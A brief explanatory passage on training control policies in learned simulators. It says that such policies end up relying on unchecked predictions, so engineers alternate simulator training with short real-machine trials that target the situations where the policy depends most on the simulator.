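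Even with plenty of outside data, a policy trained in a learned simulator will eventually rely on a prediction that nobody has checked, so engineers still have to alternate between the simulator and short runs on the real machine. Each round uses some real trials, but they test the situations where the current policy depends most on the simulator.
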